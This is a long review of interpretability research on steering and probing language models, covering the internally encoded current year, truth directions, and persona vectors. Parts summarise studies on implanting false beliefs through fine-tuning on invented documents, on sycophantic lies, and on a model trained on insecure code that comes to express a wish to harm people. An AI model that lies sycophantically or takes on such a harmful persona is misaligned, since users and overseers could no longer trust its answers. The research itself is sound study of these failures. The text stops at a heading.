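In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured a model's current year in two ways. The first uses verb tense. They gave models the fragment "In 1960 there", varied the year, and compared the probability of "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". The tense-based current year is the first year for which the present and future forms are more probable. The second measure is the year a model states when asked for the current year in ten differently worded prompts.

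The tense-based year comes from pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Across 13 models that had only been pre-trained, the tense-based year differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average. The stated year was much less stable at this stage. For OLMo2-1B, a small open model, it averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across prompts. After fine-tuning on examples of instructions and answers, the model gave 2023 every time.

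To find out where the stated year came from, van Adrichem and colleagues changed the fine-tuning data. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model settled on 2021. When they added a constant to all the years, the stated year moved by the same amount. Fine-tuning therefore taught the model to give a consistent answer, and the years in the data determined what that answer was.

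They also looked for the tense-based year inside the larger OLMo2-7B, searching for a single direction along which patching between fragments with different years would change the tense. They found one in the residual stream from layer 4 to layer 22, at the last token of the year. Patching along random directions succeeded in only 14% of cases, which is the share of pairs where the tense should have stayed the same anyway.

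This direction records whether the year in the fragment is in the past or the future, not what the current year is. Patching the token for 1960 so that the model writes "In 1960 there will" changes how the model treats that mention of 1960. Moving the present back to 1950 would also change how the model treats 1970 elsewhere in the text, but this patch need not. In the early layers, the patch worked in over 90% of cases even when the new value came from a number in a sum, such as the 1741 in "4 - 3 + 1741 is".

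Van Adrichem and colleagues found no comparable location for the stated year. They switched off attention and feed-forward layers one token at a time and measured how much the answer changed. Which tokens and layers mattered depended on whether the prompt was a question or a phrase to complete, and on whether it asked for the date or the year.

Models' answers to factual questions did not match a consistent year either. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked models for 18 facts that change regularly, such as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. For 4% of prompts, models without fine-tuning gave the answer that was correct at the end of their training data. For 81%, they gave a real but older answer, perhaps because older facts appear in more documents. A model could represent the year accurately and still be poor at retrieving the newest officeholder, so this result is weaker evidence of a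 split than a comparison of tense and stated year would be.

### Moving one year without the other

Van Adrichem and colleagues tried to move both the stated year and the tense-based year in versions of OLMo2-1B to chosen targets between 1900 and 2250. In a model fine-tuned to expect the year in its system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation), changing that prompt moved the stated year to the target in 94.6% of cases, but moved the tense-based year to the target in only 1.7%. The tense-based year stayed between 2019 and 2030 regardless of the target.

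They also fine-tuned models on data with shifted years and edited the weights directly to change either the stated year or the link between years and tenses. Each cell in the table gives the stated year first and the tense-based year second.

| Method | Target 1988 | Target 2041 | Target 2223 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 1988 / 2022 | 2041 / 2024 | 2223 / 2023 |
| Fine-tuning on shifted years | 1988 / 2020 | 2041 / 2040 | 2223 / 2022 |
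| Weight edit for the stated year | 1988 / 2023 | 2041 / 2020 | 2223 / 2020 |
| Weight edit for verb tense | 2023 / 1988 | 2023 / 2041 | 2022 / 2223 |

Fine-tuning came closest to moving both years, but only when the target was fairly near the original year. Each weight edit moved the year it targeted and left the other almost unchanged.

One could object that the tense test itself gives the model evidence about the year, since hardly any text from 1988 begins a sentence with "In 2005 there". To use invented figures, suppose the system prompt leads a model to favor 1988 over 2023 at odds of 99 to 1, and that such a fragment is a thousand times as common in text from 2023. The fragment should then lower the model's probability for 1988 to about 0.09. A predictor with a single hidden year could therefore pass the test of the stated year and fail the test of tense. A researcher could check this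 by asking the model for the current year after the same fragment.

The objection could explain the first and third rows of the table, but not the last. If both measures depended on one hidden year, an edit strong enough to move the tense to 1988 should also have moved the stated year, since the question about the current year contains no evidence against 1988. The two years also come from different sources in training, which suggests separate mechanisms.

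The split between the stated year and the tense-based year may be smaller in some newer models. With the target year in the system prompt, Qwen3.5-27B stated the right year every time and had the right tense-based year for 53.3% of targets. Size alone doesn't explain this, because Qwen3.5-9B also stated the right year every time but had the right tense-based year for only 1.1% of targets, compared with 36.2% for the much smaller Qwen3.5-2B. All of these models are small compared with the leading models of late 2026. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not try steering, so their results don't show whether a vector could move both years.

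### The year a question is about

Steering has had some success with facts. Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2025), in *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering*, made year vectors for three sizes of Meta's LLaMA 2. They ran a short text such as "2015" through the model, recorded the activations at a chosen layer, multiplied them by four, and added them to the same layer's activations at the start of a question about the "current" holder of an office. In one variant they also subtracted the activations for the word "recent", and in another they added smaller vectors at several consecutive layers.

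One set of questions was about heads of government in 175 countries. The table gives scores for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. The scores are out of 100 and measure how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one.

| Target year | Question without a year | Year stated in the question | Best steering result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 20.0 | 55.6 | 63.4 |
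| 2015 | 33.7 | 58.9 | 63.3 |
| 2020 | 43.4 | 68.3 | 69.4 |

On 9,000 more varied questions, the scores for 2022 were 13.0 without a year, 16.0 with the year stated and 19.1 with steering. Fine-tuning the model to answer for that year gave 17.7, although Govindan and colleagues had the resources for only a lighter form of fine-tuning at this size. In the 13-billion-parameter model, full fine-tuning did slightly better than steering (13.7 against 12.9).

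Steering's large gains over a question without a year are convincing. Its advantage over stating the year in the prompt is less certain, because the steering scores are the best of many combinations of vector and layer, while the prompt had a single wording. Adding the activations for "2015" at the front of a question is also much like writing "2015" there. In the two smaller models, adding the vector at one layer worked only between about layer 4 and layer 14. After layer 14, the answers returned to those for the unsteered question, perhaps because the model had already looked up the officeholder.

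Even a perfect score would not show that the vector had changed which year the model treats as the present. A model could name the prime minister of 2015 because it treats 2015 as the present, or because it treats the question as one about 2015. Stating the year in the question normally makes it do the latter. The model's verb tense would help distinguish the two, but Govindan and colleagues measured only the answers.

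Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, steered a different kind of year, the release date of a song, film or book. Using thousands of works released between 1950 and 2020, he fitted a curve through the activations of Llama 2-7b, with a point on the curve for every date. He used a curve because a single straight line misses part of how the model represents dates. To steer the model toward a given year for a work, he multiplied that year's point by 100 and added it at the last token of the title.

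Modell tested this on 1,400 other works, steering each towards 70 different years at each of 32 layers. He recorded how much probability the model gave to release years within two years of the target. Steering shifted the completions somewhat towards the target, most strongly around layers 8 and 14. The effect fell sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20. The model still answered with a year about as often as it did without steering, except when the target was in the 1950s.

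Steering a song's release date doesn't change the model's current date either, but a release date has causes, so steering it could test something that steering the current year can't: whether steering acts as an intervention or as evidence. Suppose we steer the release of Queen's "Bohemian Rhapsody" to 2015, then ask the model when the band formed. A do-operation on the release date would leave the band's formation in 1970, whereas learning that the song came out in 2015 would suggest a later band of the same name, or a reissue. Modell's experiment measured only the release year.

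### Removing a year and imposing one

If a model stores the year in several places, a researcher might disrupt that information by changing one of them, but would have to change most of them to impose a new year. Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026) report results that fit this pattern in *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*. A transcoder is a second network that imitates one feed-forward layer using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Using transcoders for Google's Gemma 2 2B, the researchers found 31 features that were active for every year they tested, and about 40 more for each year from 2020 to 2024.

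Some of these features respond to four-digit numbers, and others to topics such as the coronavirus pandemic, the names of politicians, or stock market terms. Several topic features were active on the people and events of a particular period even when the text gave no date. The model computes both kinds of feature in overlapping layers, which makes it harder to find one place to set the year.

To remove the year, Govindan and colleagues reversed the sign of the 31 shared features and increased their magnitude, then asked questions that stated a year. For 2020, the score fell from 0.908 to 0.381 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Doing the same to 31 random features lowered it only to 0.736. The score of 0.381 was also below the 0.514 for a question that stated no year, and many of the model's answers fitted neither the stated year nor the undated question. The intervention therefore removed the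 model's use of the date but also some of its accuracy.

To set the year, they amplified that year's features at nearly every token of a question that asked only about the present. The table compares the results with unsteered results for the same questions, both with and without a stated year. The last column gives the share of the gap between the two unsteered results that steering closed.

| Target year | Question without a year | Steering | Year stated in the question | Gap closed |
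|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.071 | 0.177 | 0.351 | 38% |
| 2021 | 0.085 | 0.157 | 0.370 | 25% |
| 2022 | 0.020 | 0.151 | 0.416 | 33% |
| 2023 | 0.046 | 0.209 | 0.320 | 59% |
| 2024 | 0.081 | 0.093 | 0.148 | 18% |

Govindan and colleagues suggest several reasons for the modest effect. They steered at tokens that have nothing to do with time, left words such as "current" in the question, and did not change the attention layers that carry the year to where the model uses it. They also suspect that the model represents the present redundantly, so that if some features are changed, others can restore it. A better-chosen intervention might do much more. The comparison is also somewhat biased against steering, because almost any damage to a needed component will lower a score, while raising it requires producing the right answer.

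### Old words and old facts

*Time Travel Engine* (An, Liu and colleagues, 2026) targets whole eras of English and Chinese, such as Old English (450–1150) and Early Modern English (1500–1700). The same models answered 15 tasks under instructions to write from an earlier era, then from the modern one. The earlier era's vector is the difference between the mean activations in the two conditions. Other versions of the method mixed in activations from real historical texts, fitted a curve through the eras, or did both.

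An and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-14B towards Early Modern English and asked it how to live a good life. Its answer began, "Thou shalt know thyselfe first". Steering also improved the model's predictions of historical texts that weren't used to make the vectors, especially when the vector and the text came from the same era.

Steering was less reliable at keeping facts within the target era. An and colleagues asked the steered models for lists of things such as philosophers and inventions, and measured the fraction of items that came from after that era. They compared four kinds of vector in four models. Even with the best vector for each model, the average fraction ranged from 0.19 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.30 for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen. Combining the curve with historical texts worked best only in the Qwen model without instruction tuning. In Llama and Gemma, the plain difference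 of means did better. The comparison did not include a simple instruction to avoid later items, so it doesn't show how well one would have worked.

An and colleagues then tried to separate the facts from the style. They collected sentences with the same meaning in the language of each era, found the main directions in which their activations differed, and removed those directions from the vectors. This led to more anachronisms for the oldest era, but not for the later ones, where it sometimes helped. They conclude that, for distant periods, the model does not represent when a text was written separately from how people wrote.

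For the oldest era, another possible explanation is that the vector changes only the style. Once the model has written a few words of Old English, those words are strong evidence that a telephone will not come next, so the model could get the period's facts right by conditioning on its own output. To rule this out, a researcher could keep the text in modern English and measure the probability of an anachronism before the steered model has written anything.

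### Whether there is one year to set

If a model computes verb tense from one internal state and the stated date from another, there is no single variable for do(year = 1985) to set. A researcher would have to set both states, along with whatever determines the officeholders and the vocabulary. Anything left unset would still reflect 2025, so the model could produce a speaker who gives the date as 1985 but describes the 1990s in the past tense.

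A difference-of-means vector from whole texts may have an advantage here because it also captures correlated properties, which are unwanted in a truthfulness vector but have to change along with the year. A vector computed from texts of 1985 and 2025 could contain a component for each mechanism represented at that layer. But the components would have fixed proportions, so one steering strength might not bring all of them to 1985.

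To find out, a researcher could steer towards 1985 at a range of strengths and, in separate runs from the same prompt, measure four properties at each strength: the tense after "In 2005 there", the stated year, the name of the president, and the probability of words typical of each period. The fragment "In 2005 there" can itself be evidence about the year, so the other three measurements should also follow it. The model's unsteered behavior after real texts from 1985 and 2025 would set the two ends of a scale for each measurement. If the model has one hidden year, all four measurements should imply about the same probability of 1985 at every strength. If it has several, some measurements will shift at lower strengths than others, or not at all.

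Agreement between the averages is not quite enough. Suppose steering makes the tense and the president each fit 1985 in half of all runs. The researcher then has the model write passages that contain both. The table shows how often the two should match under three simple assumptions.

| Tense and president in one passage | One hidden year, 1985 or 2025 with equal probability | Two independent hidden years | Year set to 1985 |
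|---|---|---|---|
| Both fit 1985 | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| One fits each year | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Both fit 2025 | 50% | 25% | 0% |

The first two columns have the same averages, so only the share of mixed passages can distinguish them. A high share would show that steering had produced an inconsistent period. A low share is harder to interpret, because a model that has just written "In 2005 there will be" can use those words to choose the right president, even if the wording and the choice of president depend on separate mechanisms.

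## Setting truthfulness

"Truthfulness" can refer to at least three latent variables: whether a statement is true in the simulated world, whether the simulated speaker says what they believe, and whether the model reports its own best estimate when asked a question. A steering vector for truthfulness might change any of them, and the text should continue differently in each case.

### A false alibi

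Suppose a story establishes that a thief spent Tuesday in Leeds, but he tells a detective he was in London. The statement is false and the thief is lying, but the model that wrote the line has accurately portrayed a liar. If a reader then asked the model where the thief had really been, it could answer "Leeds".

| Text | Is the statement true? | Is the speaker truthful? | Does the model misreport its own estimate? |
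|---|---|---|---|
| A thief in a story gives a false alibi | No | No | No |
| A medieval physician in a story sincerely says that bloodletting cures fever | No | Yes | No |
| A liar in a story has the facts wrong and says something true by accident | Yes | No | No |
| An assistant agrees with a user's wrong answer although its own estimate is better | No | No | Yes |

A do-operation on each variable would change the story differently. If we set the alibi to be true, the thief was in London, a hotel clerk there may remember him, and someone else committed the theft in Leeds. If we set the thief to be truthful, he was still in Leeds but now admits it. If we set the model to report its own estimates, the thief keeps lying, and only the model's answers to questions from outside the story can change.

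Even "make this statement true" is ambiguous. "The city of Chicago is in Canada" would be true if the border ran further south, if settlers had founded the city in Ontario, or if the sentence were about some other Chicago. These changes have different consequences, just as raising total cholesterol has different effects depending on whether HDL or LDL rises. A truth direction that is the same for all statements doesn't specify which change to make, so the model would have to infer that from the statement.

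### Flipping a label from FALSE to TRUE

The best-known experiments on a truth direction concern the truth of statements. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied simple factual claims in Meta's LLaMA 2 models. They excluded deception and cases where a model gives a wrong answer because the prompt asks for one.

They first used patching to find where the model might store the truth of a statement. They ran the model on a prompt containing the statement that Toronto is in Canada, then copied its activations, one at a time, into a run on a prompt containing the statement that Chicago is in Canada. Copying the activations at the end of the statement, including those at its full stop, strongly affected whether the model labelled it TRUE or FALSE.

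Next they computed a difference-of-means vector from true and false statements about cities, half of which contained "not". Without the negated statements, the vector could have recorded only how closely a city and a country are associated, since the association would usually be closer in the true statements. "Paris is not in France" is false, even though it names the same closely associated pair as the true statement "Paris is in France".

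They tested the vector on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Each prompt contained two labelled examples and a new statement, and the model had to supply the label. The score for a statement is the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. The effect of adding the vector to false statements is

(score of steered false statements − score of false statements) / (score of true statements − score of false statements)

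In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the vector to false statements covered 0.85 of the gap between their score and that of true statements. For example, if true statements scored 0.6 and false ones −0.4, this would raise the false ones to 0.45. Subtracting the vector from true statements covered 0.97 of the gap in the other direction. In *MURANO*, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on the same model with new software and got 0.88 and 0.98. This makes a coding error unlikely, although it doesn't extend the result to other models.

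A vector computed from cities therefore changes how the model labels Spanish translations, so it isn't specific to geography. It could still partly represent how likely the text is, rather than whether it is true. Marks and Tegmark computed another vector from passages that make no factual claims, some ending in a likely word and others in an unlikely one. This vector covered 0.70 and 0.54 of the gap. Among the Spanish statements, truth had a correlation of 0.95 with the probability the largest model assigned to the text, so a vector for likely text could account for much of the effect. But text probability can't explain all of it, because probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some statements where the false version was more probable, while truth probes generalised well.

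Flipping the label also doesn't show that the model now reasons as if the statement were true. Suppose steering makes the model label "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'goat'" as TRUE. If the model treated this as a fact, it should also translate "carne asada" as "grilled goat". But the vector may affect only the later computation that chooses between the labels. Shih and colleagues give a reason to take this possibility seriously: they found that part of a steering effect can stay attached to a literal label even after the labels swap meanings.

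### More than one truth direction

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, found several perpendicular directions that each control whether a model calls a statement true, so it is unclear which component to set. They searched for directions that make the model answer "Yes" when added to a false statement and "No" when deleted from a true one, without changing unrelated answers much. Combinations of five such directions flipped all answers in Qwen2.5-7B and 97% in Gemma-2-9B. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the rate fell from 100% with one direction to 27% with five.

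These directions are unlikely to be redundant copies of one truth variable. If they were, deleting one would leave the others to support the original answer. The model may need all of them to recognise a true statement. But the search also rewarded directions for changing the probabilities of the only two available answers, "Yes" and "No", and "Yes" was always the answer for a true statement, so some directions might control which word the model outputs rather than whether it judges the statement true. Either way, a high rate of flipped answers doesn't identify the variable that a do-operation on truth would have to set.

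In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating the three meanings of truthfulness. They collected statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and claims to have behaved ethically. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the others. So the model's representation of truth also covers claims about fictional worlds, such as those about Frodo in *The Lord of the Rings*.

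Two other datasets separate the truth of a statement from honesty. In one, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Ying and colleagues count true statements as lies in this dataset, because the user expects false ones. In the other, the model answers a science question on its own, then gets the same question from a user who claims expertise and prefers a different answer. Switching to the user's answer counts as a sycophantic lie, which corresponds to the last row of the table above.

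Probes trained on the five kinds of statement almost entirely failed on both datasets, scoring about 0.55. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a random lie and a random honest answer in the right order, so 0.5 is chance. On the dishonest-person data, a probe that responded only to the literal truth of statements would have scored near 0, because the labels are reversed, and one that responded only to whether the speaker met the user's expectations would have scored near 1. The actual score fits neither. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so one direction separates honest from dishonest answers under all of these definitions.

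This general direction is poor for steering. Ying and colleagues added a general direction and 14 domain-specific ones to a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B while it answered 1,024 factual questions. They compared the log probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Domain-specific directions increased the difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07. The sycophancy direction reduced it even more.

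The domain-specific directions raised the odds of the correct answer by about 5%, and the general direction lowered them by about 7%. Both effects were small. They were concentrated on questions where the model already assigned the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one, and were close to zero on the rest, so steering did not correct the model's mistakes.

Ying and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. The general direction may be a mixture of domain-specific directions, with only those directions affecting the output. It may also combine factual truth with resistance to sycophancy, which doesn't matter when the user has expressed no opinion. The result doesn't conflict with the large effects that Marks and Tegmark found, because the tasks differ. Their model labeled a complete statement, and the vector acted on the activation at the end of that statement.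 A model answering a question has to produce the statement itself, and making a statement seem true doesn't supply a missing fact.

### False sentences as evidence about the speaker

A predictor whose only task is to predict text may still represent truth, because the truth of one statement can help it predict the next. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that true statements tend to occur together, as do false ones. For example, a writer who has said that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than others to say that the Earth is flat.

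They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of events were certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. This evidence is indirect because these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that a bridge did not collapse would also contain an event labelled false.

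The argument itself is clearer in their artificial world. Every text contains two facts, each consisting of a subject and an attribute. With probability ρ the text is truthful and both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are random choices from A possibilities. A predictor that ignores the first fact gives the correct second attribute a probability of

ρ + (1 − ρ)/A

With ρ = 0.99 and A = 512, this is about 0.99. But if the first attribute was wrong, the text can't be truthful, and the correct probability is 1/512, or about 0.002. A predictor that detects the error therefore predicts much better. A small transformer trained on such texts could recall facts within about 1,000 training steps. A direction separating true from false texts appeared only after about 7,500 steps, around when the model began to assign lower probability to correct answers after a false first fact.

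The hidden variable in this world is a property of the whole text, much like the truthfulness of its speaker. The truth of an individual statement matters because it is evidence about that variable. This could explain why a direction computed from single statements sometimes affects what a simulated speaker says next. It also suggests that a statement's truth and its speaker's truthfulness may be hard to separate in ordinary factual text, where they usually agree.

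Ravfogel and colleagues then tested evidence and steering on the same variable in Llama 3 8B. The model completed sentences about which language a person speaks. After two false sentences of the same kind, the correct answer was 4.55 times less probable than after two true ones. They multiplied a difference-of-means vector for true sentences by 3 and added it to every position at layer 11. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences.

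So steering can work against the evidence in a prompt, but this doesn't establish whether it overrides that evidence or only outweighs some of it. An invented example shows the difference. Nine in ten speakers are truthful. Truthful speakers answer correctly 90% of the time, and the others 30% of the time. The table shows the probability that the next answer is correct when we don't intervene, when we steer to multiply the odds of truthfulness by 9, and when we set the speaker to be truthful.

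| False sentences so far | No steering | Odds multiplied by 9 | Speaker set to be truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.90 |

An improvement after two false sentences fits both kinds of steering, so telling them apart takes a longer run of false sentences.

Because Ravfogel and colleagues added the vector at every position, it also changed how the model represented the false sentences in the prompt. If the model then represented those sentences as true, they would be weaker evidence that the speaker was untruthful, and the correct answer would become more probable without the vector directly changing the model's representation of the speaker's truthfulness. A researcher could exclude this explanation by steering only after the false sentences.

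The right vector may depend on the context. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) computed truth vectors for the same statements with and without a relevant passage, using four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The two vectors were nearly perpendicular in the early layers and became more similar in the middle layers, but never coincided. The passage generally made the vector longer. The angle between the vectors was larger when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training than when it agreed with it. A fixed vector computed from isolated statements would therefore fit worst when a prompt conflicts with the model's knowledge, which is also when a test of steering against evidence is most informative.

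### From a premise to its consequences

If steering sets a statement to be true, what follows from it should become more probable and what contradicts it less probable. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tests this with school science questions. One question is whether New York has its shortest days in December or June. The premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter. The conclusion the model judges is one of the two answers.

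One experiment presented premises to Llama2-13b as correct, then shifted the model's representation of them towards "false" in layers 8 to 14. The shift equalled the full distance between the average representations of true and false statements. A probe for the same direction measured the probability the model assigned to the conclusion. Conclusions that followed from the premises became less probable, and conclusions that contradicted them became more probable. Both changes were as expected, but the largest was only about ten percentage points.

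The same study provides a rough comparison with changing the text. The table shows average probabilities from a difference-of-means probe in the smaller Llama2-7b.

| Premises in the prompt | Conclusion that follows from them | Conclusion that contradicts them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Presented as correct | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Presented as incorrect | 0.52 | 0.49 |

Changing "correct" to "incorrect" in the prompt lowered the probe's probability for a conclusion that followed from the premises by 34 points. That is more than three times the largest effect of steering, although the models differ in size. The comparison probably overstates the prompt's effect, because the dataset's distractor premises, which should have made no difference, moved this probe about 60% as much as relevant ones did. Some of the probe's response to text was therefore not inference. Both results come from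 probes rather than generated text.

Still, the steering result is evidence that a truth direction does more than select a label, because the model used the premise's altered truth status when it processed a later sentence. The effect may be small because the words of the premise were still in the prompt, where later layers could evaluate them again.

Changing what a model represents may work better than changing whether it counts a claim as true. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) tested this kind of change on models that process both images and text. Given a national flag, a model had to identify the country, recall its capital, and answer a question about that capital. In 40 cases, changing the internal components for the country could redirect the final answer to one that fitted the new country. Changing the components for the capital as well gave more control. With a truth vector,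 the model must infer how a false statement could have come to be true, but replacing one country with another specifies what has changed.

The layer at which a representation is inserted also matters. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) examines questions that need two steps, such as finding a person's employer and then the city where that employer is based. After fine-tuning taught models a new fact for the first step, they answered only about 30% of the questions in a set selected for this difficulty. The models had learned to say the new name, but training had not produced the internal representation they needed to look up the next fact. Inserting the original model's representation of that name could restore the second step, depending on whether the insertion came before or after the middle of the network, where the lookup begins. For the same reason, a steered belief could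 fail to affect the model's answers to related questions, even if the model states the belief confidently.

A model's written reasoning can also show whether an imposed answer fits with its other beliefs. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), a model steered towards a wrong answer sometimes invented claims to support it and sometimes gave reasons from which it didn't follow. The first kind of reasoning at least resembles a description of a consistent world in which the answer is true. The second suggests that steering changed the model's conclusion without changing the beliefs behind it.

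### Stating the same fact in the prompt

Telling a model a false fact has long been a strong alternative to editing its internals. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) found that stating a changed fact in the prompt led models to get more of its consequences right than three weight-editing methods did.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested more distant consequences. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared three ways of doing this: a persuasive prompt, direct edits to the weights, and fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents written as if the fact were true. They then asked the model about safety rules in bakery kitchens, or for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, without mentioning the false fact. The prompt and the documents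 both affected these indirect answers, but the direct edits mostly did not.

When a second model argued against the false fact for four turns, models given the fact only in the prompt often abandoned it. Models trained on the documents usually defended it, unless it contradicted basic science or history. A belief can therefore influence many others and still be easy to overturn, so a steered belief that changed the model's beliefs about its consequences could still be acting as ordinary evidence.

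Slocum and colleagues did not test activation steering, but their questions would work well for testing it. A researcher could steer a model to treat the statement that "carne" means "goat" as true, ask it to translate menus, and compare its answers with those of a model given the claim in its prompt. If steering changes only whether the model labels the statement true, the menu translations will not change.

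One weakness of prompting is that a model can use a false claim in its prompt while still representing it as false. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) observed this in Qwen3-8B. When the ordinary model went along with a false fact in its prompt, it nearly always mentioned that the fact came from there. They also translated activations from the middle layers into the words those activations made more likely, and words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared more often than they did without a false fact.

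They then fine-tuned the model on documents about thousands of invented facts, placing each fact in a special tag before a document that assumed it. After training on ten thousand facts, the share of answers to simple questions that used a new fact in the tag rose from 0.09 to 0.86, counting only answers that did not cite the prompt. The words indicating falsehood largely disappeared from the middle layers.

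The model still observes the tag, but training changed what the tag is evidence for. Documents after the tag came from worlds where the fact held, so a good predictor would learn to expect such a world when it sees the tag. Prompting with the tag is therefore much more like setting the fact, even though nobody edits the activations. But when users questioned the answers and said that authoritative sources disagreed, this model retracted false facts more often than models that were each trained on documents about a single fact. If a do-operation had set the fact, such objections would give the model no reason to retract it.

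## Setting a persona

A predictor infers a speaker's temperament, aims, knowledge and way of writing, as well as whether they are truthful. Its whole estimate of who is speaking is a persona. Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that the assistant in a chat program is also a persona. In their view, pre-training teaches a model to predict many kinds of speakers, and later training on conversations refines its estimate of one of them, the Assistant.

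On this account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that reply. This would explain why a model trained only to write insecure code may also express a wish to harm people, since someone who writes such code is more likely to express such a wish. When the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, the wider misbehaviour does not appear. The same replies are no longer evidence of malice because the request explains them, much as the truth serum explained the speaker's truthfulness.

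A character description in a prompt also has several possible explanations. After "You are a ruthless investor", the speaker could be such an investor, an assistant playing one, or a figure in a satire. A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait or role, and adding it changes the activations without supplying any text to explain. The result could still be an investor, an assistant playing one, or an assistant that only uses an investor's vocabulary.

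### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as an automatic way to turn a trait description into a steering vector. *Steer Like the LLM* re-runs their procedure. For each trait, a language model writes 20 questions for computing the vector, 20 more for testing it, five instructions calling for the trait and five calling for its opposite. The model under study answers each question in the first set ten times under each instruction, which gives 1,000 answers on each side. Judge models discard answers that are incoherent or fail to follow the instruction. The researcher computes a difference-of-means vector from the remaining answers and adds it while the model answers new questions without an instruction.

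The table gives average scores out of 100 for three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. The steering strengths keep the text about as coherent as prompted text. The last column is for vectors trained to reproduce the prompt's effect on the activations and added at every layer.

| Model | Prompt | Difference of means at one layer | Trained vectors at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
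| Llama-3.2-3B | 91.5 | 28.9 | 95.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.7 | 30.2 | 91.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.6 | 34.8 | 83.6 |

The ordinary persona vector does far worse than the prompt in all three models, but a fixed vector doesn't have to. The ordinary vector's scores rose to between 46 and 75 when the text was allowed to be somewhat less coherent.

How much steering appears to harm a model's other abilities depends on how one measures the harm. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chen and colleagues found stronger steering lowered scores on tests such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU scores barely changed even as its longer answers became incoherent. A multiple-choice test may miss such damage because the model only has to pick a letter. *PERSONA* (2026) reports no loss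 on MMLU when it combined several persona vectors, but its method chose steering strengths near zero for those questions, so there was little steering that could have lowered the scores.

Some personas are much easier to steer towards than others. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering scored 90.8 for personality traits, 67.1 for archetypes such as pirates, and 51.4 for public figures such as Marie Curie, while prompting scored 87.9, 88.7 and 89.1. Bas and Novak suggest that steering struggles to supply knowledge or a complex identity that isn't already active in the context. A fixed vector is also poorly suited to such personas. Making an answer more outgoing may take much the same change for every question, but answering as Curie takes a different change for a question about radium than for one about Warsaw.

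Even simple traits may not be separate variables. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites two studies of the Big Five, a standard set of personality dimensions. One found that the steering directions for the five dimensions depend on one another. The other found that such directions work well for reading a trait from the activations but less well for changing it.

### Activations under a prompt and under a vector

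If persona vectors work by recreating the effect of a prompt, they should produce activations similar to those the prompt produces. *Steer Like the LLM* tests this by running the same answer through a model with and without the instruction that produced it, then taking the difference in activations at each token. When the instruction called for sycophancy, Llama-3.2-3B's activations changed a great deal at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas a fixed vector changes them equally at every token.

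The study then measures how far each kind of steering is from the prompt's effect, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is as far off as no steering. At the layer where the researchers added a single vector, the distance was above 1, so the steered activations resembled the prompted ones less than unsteered activations did. The distance fell below 1 in later layers, which had apparently reshaped the added vector into something closer to what the prompt produces.

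However, different instructions for the same trait also produced different activations, so there is no single prompted state to match. From layer 10 onwards, the best trained imitation was closer to its prompt than equivalent prompts were to one another. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) found that simple maps, such as shifting all the activations by a fixed amount, reproduce most of a prompt's effect on them, and suggests that this may be part of why steering works. Its prompts asked the model to attend to a story's topic or emotion, so the result may not extend to personas.

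The prompt tells an assistant to behave sycophantically, so a vector that perfectly reproduced the prompt's effect would put the model in the state it has when it predicts an assistant following that instruction. That state may differ from the one it has when it predicts a sycophant.

### The Assistant Axis

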